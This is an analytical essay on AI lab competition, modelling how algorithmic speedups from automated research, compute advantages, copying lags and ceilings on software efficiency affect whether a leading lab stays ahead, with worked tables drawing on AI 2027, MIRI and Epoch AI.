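DeepSeek released R1, an open reasoning model, in January 2025. OpenAI had released the first reasoning model, o1, as a preview in September 2024 and in full that December. R1 therefore came about four months after the preview and one month after the full version. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* counts from the preview and calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model, though it hadn't fully caught up. Meta's Llama 3, the open model that matched GPT-4's abilities, had come more than a year after GPT-4.

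AI 2027 argues that OpenAI's true lead over DeepSeek was longer than a month. OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for many months, so it presumably had an internal model about as good as R1 a few months before o1 came out. DeepSeek must also have had R1 for some time before releasing it, but if it was in a hurry to catch up, probably not for as long as OpenAI had held back its own model.

DeepSeek did this with little training compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3, the model underneath R1, took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a sixth of GPT-4's total. The improved R1 of May 2025 took 4.0 × 10^24. The difference suggests that adding reasoning required only about a fifth more compute, so a lab that knew reasoning was worth pursuing did not need a very large cluster to copy it.

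The May version of R1 scored 142.2 on Epoch AI's index, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0), which Anthropic had released three months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Claude used about eight times as much compute. These figures exclude the compute that DeepSeek spent on experiments, and they don't show how much it learned from other labs' models.

R1 is therefore good evidence that a leader can't keep a broad idea such as reasoning to itself for long. It is weaker evidence on whether DeepSeek could have found the idea first. DeepSeek did not go on to overtake the American labs, and its V3.2 model, released in December 2025, was more than seven points behind the best closed model.

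### Why catching up is faster than leading

Catching up has taken far fewer resources than advancing the frontier. In December 2025, MIRI, a research institute concerned with risks from advanced AI, published an estimate that catch-up progress runs at 16x to 60x a year, compared with roughly 3x to 10x at the frontier.

MIRI used scores on the Artificial Analysis index and Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. For each score from 5 to 65, in steps of five, it found the first model to reach that score and then each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. It fitted a line through each score's models to estimate how fast the compute requirement fell. The median rate was 16x a year. An average weighted toward scores that many models had reached was 57x, which MIRI rounds to 60x. Its best guess, taking other research into account, is 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to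 200x.

The rate varied widely by score. It was 2x a year at a score of 50 and about 30,000x at 45. The line for 45 begins with xAI's Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. A week or so later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score with much less, and nobody thinks algorithms improved that much in a week. One critic argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 accounted for the whole result. When MIRI removed both models, the weighted average fell to 44x, the median stayed at 16x, and the critic withdrew the claim.

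Other objections remain. Developers may have tuned later models to the tests, and reasoning models use more inference compute, which the method doesn't count. Ho and colleagues had tried the same approach and found a median of about 10x a year, but considered it too unreliable for their main estimate.

MIRI and the critic disagreed more about the method than about the forecast. MIRI forecast that by September 2026 a model could match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with a twentieth of its training compute, and the critic forecast about a thirteenth. Both forecasts are hard to check because Artificial Analysis has since changed its index.

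MIRI gives several reasons why followers can move faster than the leader. They can train on data that the leader's model produced. They know the capability is achievable, and sometimes roughly how the leader achieved it. The leader may also face steeply diminishing returns, so that its last improvement takes an enormous amount of compute that a follower with better methods does not need.

The rate determines how long a follower with less compute would need to match a particular model. The table assumes the follower's training compute stays constant, so a follower that kept adding chips would match the model sooner.

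| Follower's training compute | At 3x a year | At 16x a year | At 60x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the leader's | 7.6 months | 3.0 months | 2.0 months |
| A third | 12 months | 4.8 months | 3.2 months |
| A tenth | 25 months | 10 months | 6.7 months |

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 did even better than the figures in the right-hand column. Less than six months after GPT-5 came out, it scored 148.2 to GPT-5's 150.0 with about an eleventh of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. The comparison is rough because Kimi K2.5 scored slightly lower and Epoch AI calls its estimate of GPT-5's compute speculative.

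These rates describe how fast followers reach a fixed target. They can't be used to predict when a follower will overtake the leader, because followers have no model stronger than the leader's newest one to learn from.

### Why shared methods favour the lab with more compute

If every idea spread immediately, the leader would have no algorithmic advantage, but it could still have the best models. Pilz, Heim and Brown explain why by separating two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect makes a given capability cheaper, so labs with less money can afford it. The performance effect lets a given amount of money buy a more capable model, which also benefits the labs with the most money.

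Suppose a leader has four times a follower's training compute and both labs quadruple their software efficiency. The follower can now train a model as good as the leader's original one, but the leader still has four times the follower's effective compute.

Pilz and colleagues conclude that the largest investors in compute will usually reach new capabilities first, while older capabilities spread to everyone else. Their measure of efficiency is based on money, so it reflects both cheaper chips and better algorithms. In their example, the cost of training a system to classify images with 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

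A leading lab with more compute than its rivals can stay ahead even after its methods spread, but one with less compute needs to keep its methods secret. Anthropic was in that position during 2025, when it had about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute. If OpenAI had learned everything Anthropic knew and used its own chips equally well, it would have been ahead.

Pilz and colleagues allow for exceptions, such as tasks with a performance ceiling, where the largest investors lose their advantage. Programs could already read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so extra compute adds almost nothing. AI research seems unlikely to reach such a ceiling soon, but a follower could become good enough for many commercial uses while remaining well behind in research. A small advantage can also be very valuable in direct competition, such as financial trading.

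The basic model also assumes that labs have equal access to new methods. Pilz and colleagues think this is unrealistic because the biggest companies can hire more researchers and keep their discoveries secret. They add that if AI becomes good enough to improve algorithms or chips, these companies could use more automated researchers to increase their advantage.

The measured lags suggest that followers currently benefit from more than the leader's methods. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's training compute would be 11 months behind even if it had all the leader's methods. Open models trained with perhaps a tenth of the compute are only about four to seven months behind. Likely reasons are distillation and tuning to public tests, which make followers look closer to the frontier than their own research would take them.

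### What could lengthen the lag

A leader could stop releasing its best models, leaving rivals with no answers to distil, no model to rent and less evidence of what was possible. In AI 2027, OpenBrain calls Agent-2 too dangerous to release, but it also wants to concentrate on its own research and still sees large gains from further training. Withholding a model is expensive for a lab that relies on sales to pay for chips, though, and employees can still leave.

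Better security would slow the spread of methods but would also slow research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing information into compartments so that fewer people know all of it. Their first two levels of protection are ordinary good practice, but the highest two could require isolated buildings, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. They expect protecting methods to interfere more with daily work than protecting weights would, because a lab can keep weights on a few servers but its researchers have to talk to each other.

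Automated research could make this trade-off easier. Dean expects the number of people at the leading lab with access to recent secrets to fall from about 2,000 in 2026 to 200 and then 100 during 2027, as AI does more of the work. But he thinks one spy would probably remain among the 200, and that the lab could not protect its secrets from the most capable governments until 2028. He doesn't expect American labs to tighten office and staff security much before the end of 2026, partly because strong open models make secrecy less valuable.

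Followers also have AI systems that can search for the same ideas, so secrecy may delay them less as those systems improve. But a leader whose research is faster makes more progress during the same lag. At a progress multiplier of 2.6, roughly what METR's assessment implies for Anthropic, the leader makes about ten months of algorithmic progress at the old pace in the four months before a rival catches up.

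## How much extra compute would offset a leader's faster research?

Suppose AI makes a leading lab's algorithmic research 2.6 times as fast, roughly what METR's assessment implies for Anthropic. A follower whose AI makes its research twice as fast would need about twice as many chips as the leader to keep pace. A follower that gets no help from AI would need about 11 times as many. If AI made the leader's research 10 times as fast, as AI 2027 projects for June 2027, a follower without AI help would need over 300 times as many, which is more chips than exist.

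These break-even figures and those below are worked examples, not published forecasts. Unless otherwise noted, they are based on the assumptions that software efficiency triples every year without AI, that the two labs start with equally good methods, and that the follower always has R times the leader's compute. The leader's progress multiplier is m.

### How long a head start in chips lasts

Start with a follower that gets no help from AI and learns nothing from the leader. After t years its software efficiency has grown by a factor of 3^t and the leader's by 3^(mt). The leader's effective compute overtakes the follower's when the ratio between those two factors reaches R, which happens after

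t = ln R ÷ ((m − 1) × ln 3)

| Follower's compute | m = 1.5 | m = 2.6 | m = 4 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x the leader's | 15 months | 4.7 months | 2.5 months | 26 days |
| 5x | 35 months | 11 months | 5.9 months | 59 days |
| 10x | 50 months | 16 months | 8.4 months | 85 days |
| 2x, if software improves 6x a year | 9.3 months | 2.9 months | 1.5 months | 16 days |

The entry for a multiplier of 4 and twice the compute is easy to check. In 2.5 months, the leader makes ten months of ordinary algorithmic progress and the follower makes 2.5. The difference is 7.5 months of progress, about the time software efficiency takes to double if it triples every year.

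Extra chips for the follower delay the leader only briefly, because the software gap grows exponentially. At a multiplier of 4, each doubling of the follower's compute delays the leader by another 2.5 months. Going from twice to ten times the leader's chips costs five times as much and adds six months of delay.

Assuming a constant multiplier overstates how long extra compute would keep a follower ahead if AI keeps getting better at research. In AI 2027 the multiplier rises from 4 in March 2027 to 10 in June. If it rises exponentially between those dates, as Kokotajlo and Lifland interpolate in their simulation, a follower with five times OpenBrain's compute would stay ahead for a little over three months, instead of six with a constant multiplier.

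At a multiplier of 1.5, though, even a twofold advantage in chips lasts the follower more than a year. In that time it could improve its own AI, hire some of the leader's staff or buy more chips.

### Using the extra chips for research

A follower can also use its extra chips to run more experiments. If research speed rises with the compute exponent a, a lab with R times the experiment compute does research R^a times as fast. It matches the leader's speed when R^a = m, so the break-even ratio is

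R = m^(1 ÷ a)

A follower that reaches this ratio never loses its head start. The table gives the ratio for the exponent of 0.4 that AI 2027 guesses (0.398 before rounding) and for the other exponents mentioned earlier.

| Compute exponent | m = 1.5 | m = 2.6 | m = 4 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 (the unadjusted poll) | 6x | 75x | 500x | over 30,000x |
| 0.4 (AI 2027's guess) | 2.8x | 11x | 33x | over 300x |
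| Two-thirds (from spending shares) | 1.8x | 4.2x | 8x | 32x |
| 1 | 1.5x | 2.6x | 4x | 10x |

An exponent of 0.4 may understate how much compute the follower needs, since the polls implied at most 0.3 for a lab that gains compute. At 0.3, the follower would need about 100 times the leader's chips to match a multiplier of 4.

A follower with fewer chips than the table lists can still delay the leader. With an exponent of 0.4, twice the compute makes the follower's research 1.3 times as fast. A leader with a multiplier of 1.5 then needs about three and a half years to overtake it, instead of 15 months. With a multiplier of 4, the same research speedup delays the leader by only about a week. The extra experiments help most when the leader's advantage is small. A follower with five times the chips would never fall behind a leader with a multiplier of 1.5.

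The bottom rows of the table, which look encouraging for compute-rich labs, combine assumptions that fit badly together. AI raises the progress multiplier partly by supplying more labour to a fixed stock of chips. If research speed is the product of labour to the power 1 − a and compute to the power a, AI must multiply labour by m^(1 ÷ (1 − a)) to produce a multiplier of m. A multiplier of 10 therefore takes about 46 times the labour if a is 0.4, 1,000 times if a is two-thirds, and ten billion times if a is 0.9. If a is 1, no amount of labour helps. If compute matters that much, the leader would hardly ever reach a multiplier of 10 by adding AI workers, so the follower would rarely need ten times the chips to offset it.

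Better judgment could still produce a large multiplier when compute is the bottleneck. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine an AI that is far better than people at choosing experiments but worse at carrying them out. They argue that if it chose experiments N times as valuable, research would go N times as fast, whatever limited the rest of the process. A leader with that kind of AI could have a multiplier of 10, and a follower would need exactly ten times the leader's chips to keep up.

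The supply of chips also limits how large a multiplier extra compute can offset. In AI 2027, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI compute in August 2027, so everyone else together has four times as much. If they combined all of it, they could offset a multiplier of only 1.7 with an exponent of 0.4, or 2.5 with an exponent of two-thirds. OpenBrain's multiplier that month is 25. The leading lab's actual share was only 10% to 15% at the end of 2025, but with an exponent of 0.4, the rest of the world's combined chips could have offset a multiplier of at most about 2.4.

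### A follower that learns the leader's methods

So far the follower has learned nothing from the leader, although open-weight models have recently matched the leading labs' released models after about four to seven months. Suppose instead that every method the leader finds reaches the follower after a fixed lag of L years. The follower's software is then always as good as the leader's was L years ago, and the gap in software efficiency settles at

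3^(m × L)

This is also the break-even compute ratio, because a follower with that many times the leader's chips would have the same effective compute.

| Lag | m = 1.5 | m = 2.6 | m = 4 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.3x | 1.6x | 2.1x | 6.2x |
| 4 months | 1.7x | 2.6x | 4.3x | 39x |
| 6 months | 2.3x | 4.2x | 9x | 243x |

Copying the leader's algorithms can keep a follower level when the leader's research multiplier is low. Without copying, a leader with a multiplier of 1.5 eventually overtakes any follower that uses its extra chips only for training. A follower that copies with a six-month lag can stay level indefinitely with 2.3 times the leader's chips. At a multiplier of 10, the leader makes five years of ordinary progress in six months, so the follower would need 243 times the leader's compute, which no follower could have.

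The result is very sensitive to the lag, because halving the lag reduces the compute gap to its square root. A follower three months behind a leader with a multiplier of 10 would need 16 times the chips. Learning the leader's methods three months sooner would help that follower as much as having 16 times as many chips. Security at the leading lab therefore matters more as research accelerates.

AI researchers could also shorten the lag by helping the follower reproduce what it learns, just as tighter secrecy could lengthen it.

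A follower with spare chips could also make up for a weaker model by running it for longer. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, a lab can match a model with ten times the effective training compute by using 10 to 100 times as much inference compute on the same task, with a default of 100. To close a ninefold gap, the follower would therefore need 9 to 81 times the inference compute for each task. It could do this for its hardest problems, but doing it for everything would leave it with far fewer AI workers than the leader.

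Epoch AI also says the trade works only within a few factors of ten. Beyond that, a model too small for a task will fail however long it runs, so the lab has to train a bigger one.

### A follower with its own AI researchers

Real followers use AI in their research too, so the earlier formulas need a multiplier for the follower, f. Without copying, the time until the leader overtakes the follower depends on the difference, m − f. The compute the follower needs to match the leader's research speed depends on the ratio, m ÷ f.

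With copying, the answer also depends on whether the labs have different ideas. If they make different discoveries and each learns the other's after the same lag, each lab has all of the other's old ideas plus its own recent ones, and the gap settles at 3^((m − f) × L). But if both labs would find the same ideas in the same order, the follower's own research adds nothing, because it learns the leader's old discoveries before it can make them itself. The gap then stays as large as in the last table.

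| Leader's and follower's multipliers | Time for the leader to overtake a follower with 2x the compute | Compute needed to match research speed (exponent 0.4) | Gap if each learns the other's different ideas after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 and 1 | 4.7 months | 11x | 2.4x |
| 2.6 and 2 | 13 months | 1.9x | 1.4x |
| 4 and 2 | 3.8 months | 5.7x | 3x |
| 10 and 4 | 38 days | 10x | 27x |

The second row may be the closest to the present. No one has measured the follower's multiplier at any lab, but rivals can rent the leader's released models or use their own, so a multiplier near 2 is plausible if the leader's is 2.6. A follower with twice the leader's chips could then match its research speed. OpenAI had 1.5 times Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025, which would not quite have been enough.

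The last row shows the same follower at a later point. Its multiplier has doubled from 2 to 4, but it needs ten times the leader's chips because the leader's multiplier has nearly quadrupled.

DeepCent faces the same ratio in AI 2027, with a multiplier of 10 against OpenBrain's 25 in August 2027. By the forecasters' rule that a tenth of the compute gives 0.4 of the speed, DeepCent would need ten times OpenBrain's compute to keep up, or twice the world's AI compute. Even if speed rose in proportion to compute (an exponent of 1), it would need two and a half times OpenBrain's compute, or half the world's AI compute.

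### When ideas get harder to find

The formulas above assume that each year of research produces the same percentage gain, however many good ideas researchers have already used up. Kokotajlo and Lifland deliberately leave diminishing returns out of the multiplier and account for them in the time they expect human researchers to need, roughly 118 years. A threefold gain in each of those years would improve software by a factor of about 10^56, far more than they can have intended, so the later years must bring much smaller gains.

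Diminishing returns help a compute-rich follower. If the return to research is about 1, as Cunningham and his co-authors estimate, a lab that permanently doubles its research effort ends up with software only twice as efficient as it would have had. Suppose both labs' human staff and chips keep growing fast enough for the follower's software to triple every year, and the leader's AI multiplies its own effort by a constant m. The gap in software efficiency after t years is then

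m − (m − 1) × 3^(−t)

The leader's advantage from its methods starts at 1 and levels off at its multiplier, m. A leader with a multiplier of 4 therefore never overtakes a follower with five times the chips. It still overtakes a follower with twice the chips, but after 4.4 months instead of 2.5. A leader with a multiplier of 1.5 never overtakes a follower with twice the chips, even if the follower learns nothing from the leader.

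If the follower's extra chips also speed up its research, with an exponent of 0.4, the break-even compute ratio for a multiplier of m is m to the power 1 ÷ 1.4. That comes to 1.3x for a multiplier of 1.5, 2x for 2.6, 2.7x for 4 and 5.2x for 10. A real follower might reach these ratios. In the earlier table, the ratio for the same exponent and a multiplier of 10 was over 300x. Whether ideas get harder to find therefore affects the answer as much as the compute exponent does.

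The right size of this correction is uncertain. In *GATE*, software progress slows as efficiency rises, but with Epoch AI's default value it slows much less than a return of 1 implies. With that default, a constant multiplier of 4 would eventually produce a gap of about 76x instead of 4x. The value used above is at the upper end of the range that Epoch AI considers plausible.

A constant multiplier is the more doubtful assumption, because better software also makes the leader's AI better at research. In Davidson's model, if the return to research effort, r, stays above 1, the multiplier keeps rising and the gap doesn't level off.

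If r is about 4, as Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate, a leader would pull away from almost any follower. If r is 1.2, as Davidson estimated at the time, the acceleration would be weaker and could easily stop, since r falls as software approaches its limits. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, Erdil and Barnett think r is probably below or near 1 once the need for data and experiments is counted. If r starts above 1, Erdil and Barnett expect it to drop below 1 soon after the acceleration begins, so that efficiency improves less than tenfold. If they are right, a follower with ten times the leader's compute would have enough to offset the leader's entire software explosion.

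### How much room software has left

Software can't improve forever on the same chips. In AI 2027's example, the cost of training a GPT-4-class model halves only five to ten times, for a total gain of 32x to 1,024x. AI working at a hundred times the human pace would use up the remaining five to ten years of progress in 18 to 37 days. But the example covers only the cost of an old capability, and research might still produce new capabilities after that cost stopped falling.

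Forecasters who model the whole course of AI development have assumed very different ceilings on software efficiency. In Davidson's 2023 model, it can improve by at most a factor of 10^12, which *GATE* explains is the ratio of two estimates. Cotra estimated in 2020 that a human brain performs the equivalent of about 10^24 FLOP in its first 30 years, and Davidson's median estimate for training an AI that matches people at everything was 10^36 FLOP. An AI that learned as efficiently as a brain would therefore need 10^12 times less compute.

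Epoch AI's *GATE* uses a default of 100,000, with a range from 50 to 100,000,000. Epoch AI calls this default highly speculative, and it considered two arguments besides the one about the brain. Kokotajlo and Lifland report the default as 10,000, which they consider far too low.

One argument is based on image recognition. The theoretical minimum compute to train a system for a standard test is about 10^11 FLOP, and the best system at the time had used 4 × 10^21, so the room for improvement might be ten orders of magnitude. The other argument is that algorithms have improved by about four orders of magnitude since 2014 and have a more than 50% chance of improving by another four. This second figure is a floor rather than an estimate of the limit, because a trend that probably continues for ten years might continue for longer.

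The brain's efficiency isn't a firm limit either. In a comment on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, one of its authors accepted that software might surpass it. The paper estimated the limits by asking various people how large such gains could be. The author conceded that the uncertainty was much wider than the paper modelled, and that it should have given more probability to very dramatic explosions.

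The next table shows how long each ceiling would last if software tripled every year at the human pace and then abruptly stopped improving. It compares a leader with a multiplier of 10 and a follower with a multiplier of 4, and assumes neither copies the other.

| Ceiling on software gains | Years at the human pace | Leader reaches it (m = 10) | Follower reaches it (f = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32x (five halvings) | 3.2 | 3.8 months | 9.5 months |
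| 1,024x (ten halvings) | 6.3 | 7.6 months | 19 months |
| 10,000x | 8.4 | 10 months | 25 months |
| 100,000x (GATE) | 10.5 | 13 months | 31 months |
| 10^12x (Davidson) | 25 | 30 months | 75 months |

The leader's advantage can be very large before the follower reaches the ceiling. With a ceiling of 100,000x, the leader gets there after 13 months, when the follower's software is only 100 times as good as at the start, so the gap is 1,000x. The follower closes it over the next year and a half. If the follower copies the leader's methods with a six-month lag, it reaches the ceiling six months after the leader, whatever its own multiplier.

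Once both labs have reached the software ceiling, their software is equally efficient and the ratio of their effective compute equals the ratio of their chips. A follower with twice the leader's compute can train a model with twice the effective compute or run about twice as many AI workers. The progress multiplier stops mattering because there are no more improvements to find. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the multiplier to plateau far above 1,000, though they say this is speculative. Even if they are right, a high multiplier would only bring a lab to the ceiling sooner.

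Assuming an abrupt ceiling probably exaggerates both the size of the gap and how quickly it closes. In *GATE*, software's growth rate is proportional to the distance left to the ceiling, counted in factors of ten. Software that has gained 316x out of a possible 100,000x is halfway there, so it improves at half its original rate. For the same two labs, this rule slows the leader long before it slows the follower, and the gap peaks at about 43x after 19 months instead of 1,000x after 13 months. But the follower also slows as it approaches the ceiling, so without copying the leader's advances it would take more than seven years from the start to get within a factor of two of the leader.

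According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, Davidson estimated in a 2023 report that there was a 65% chance software progress would accelerate once AI had fully automated AI research. In the median case where it did, effective compute would rise by a factor of 100 to 1,000. A follower that missed that gain completely would need 100 to 1,000 times the leader's chips to match its effective compute until the follower's software caught up. Davidson later gave a 50% chance that three years of normal progress would fit into one.

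A lab may also reach a limit that applies only to its current kind of system. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's Agent-4 is about 4,000 times less compute-efficient than the human brain in September 2027. If software efficiency tripled every year at the human pace and OpenBrain's research ran 50 times faster, OpenBrain would close that gap in about eight weeks. In the scenario, it approaches the limits of the Agent-4 design and then moves to a substantially different one. Each new design could restore the leader's advantage just as a follower was about to catch up, provided the leader found the design.

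### Whether the winner takes everything

Kokotajlo expects strong returns to scale in AI. He thinks winner-take-all dynamics will intensify once AI systems start improving AI faster and faster, and that small companies will find it very hard to compete with giant data centres and training runs. The war games he runs with his colleagues therefore usually include one leading company and a few close followers.

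The part of this argument about chips favours whichever lab has the most of them, so it gives no reason to think that a leader with better methods would beat a follower with bigger data centres. To do that, the leader needs a software advantage that speeds up its further software progress, as happens when r stays well above 1, and its methods have to spread slowly. In the calculations above, the software gap must grow larger than the follower's compute advantage before the follower gets the leader's methods. At a multiplier of 10 and a six-month lag, it easily does. At a multiplier of 2.6 and a four-month lag, the gap is 2.6x, so a follower with three times the chips would stay in front.

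Kokotajlo's expectation is much easier to defend for a company like OpenBrain, which has both algorithmic speedups and a compute advantage, than for Anthropic in 2025, which had fewer chips than OpenAI.

The opposing view is that compute drives AI progress and that automated research will not change this. Kokotajlo and Lifland break it into four claims: training compute matters far more than algorithms; experiment compute matters far more for finding algorithms than the number or quality of researchers; much algorithmic progress is really adaptation to larger amounts of compute; and algorithms will be close to their limits by the time AI has automated AI research.

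Each claim changes a different part of the calculation. If algorithms mattered less, so that software only doubled every year, a twofold advantage in chips would last four months instead of 2.5 at a multiplier of 4, which is a small change. If experiment compute matters most, the exponent is close to 1, and the leader needs far better judgment to reach a high multiplier. If algorithmic progress follows compute, the leader's software gains slow down when its chip stock stops growing as fast, while the follower's larger runs reveal improvements that the leader can't test. If algorithms are near their limits, the ceiling is low and the labs soon differ only in chips.

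Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that compute is important for both training and experiments, and say that their forecasts already allow for it. But the researchers they surveyed thought a company staffed entirely by its best people would make progress about six times as fast as one staffed by its median people, with the same compute. They add that AI companies pay their top researchers very highly, that models have kept improving for a fixed amount of compute, and that AI systems have advantages over people in working together. They also doubt that algorithms will be near their limits when AI automates research, because AI might still be less efficient than a person at that stage, and brains have known inefficiencies.

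The survey asked eight respondents for guesses, so it is weak support for a precise number. High salaries are weak evidence too, because one would expect them even if compute mattered much more than people. A lab with a large stock of chips can afford to pay a great deal for a small improvement in how it uses them. For example, a researcher who made OpenAI's $5 billion of research and development compute in 2024 1% more productive would have been worth $50 million that year.

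Models have improved at a fixed cost, which shows that algorithms matter, but Kokotajlo and Lifland concede that some of this improvement comes from distillation, which doesn't help a leader stay ahead. They are more persuasive in doubting that algorithms are near a limit, since software has improved several-fold a year for more than a decade and nobody has shown that the gains are running out. But even if the limit is far off, a lab could still need more chips to run the experiments that lead to further improvements.

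### Using a temporary lead

If software can improve only so far, or if methods eventually spread, a leader with fewer chips has only a temporary advantage. It gets a lasting benefit only if it uses that time to make a change the follower can't copy.

In AI 2027, American defence officials worry that an AI might be so good at cyberwarfare that a six-month lead would leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". At a multiplier of 10, six months would bring five years of ordinary software progress, so the concern is plausible. But the scenario also shows how a weaker rival could protect itself by isolating its systems. After China steals Agent-2 in February 2027, the US attacks DeepCent's systems but does little immediate damage, because China has already cut its main data centre off from outside networks.

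Physical attacks could shift the balance of chips directly. In AI 2027, the Pentagon draws up plans to strike Chinese data centres, and some Chinese officials want to act against Taiwan, whose chipmaker TSMC makes more than 80% of America's AI chips. A follower could try to destroy or cut off the leader's compute as well, and a small lead in software might make it more willing to take that risk.

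A leader could instead try to turn its better software into more chips. It can buy or rent existing chips, as Anthropic did from SpaceX, but making new ones takes much longer than most of the leads calculated above. Epoch AI's *GATE* cites a study of 635 chip factories, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region, to go from the start of construction to production. Epoch AI's model allows faster construction, but the cost rises very steeply with the pace.
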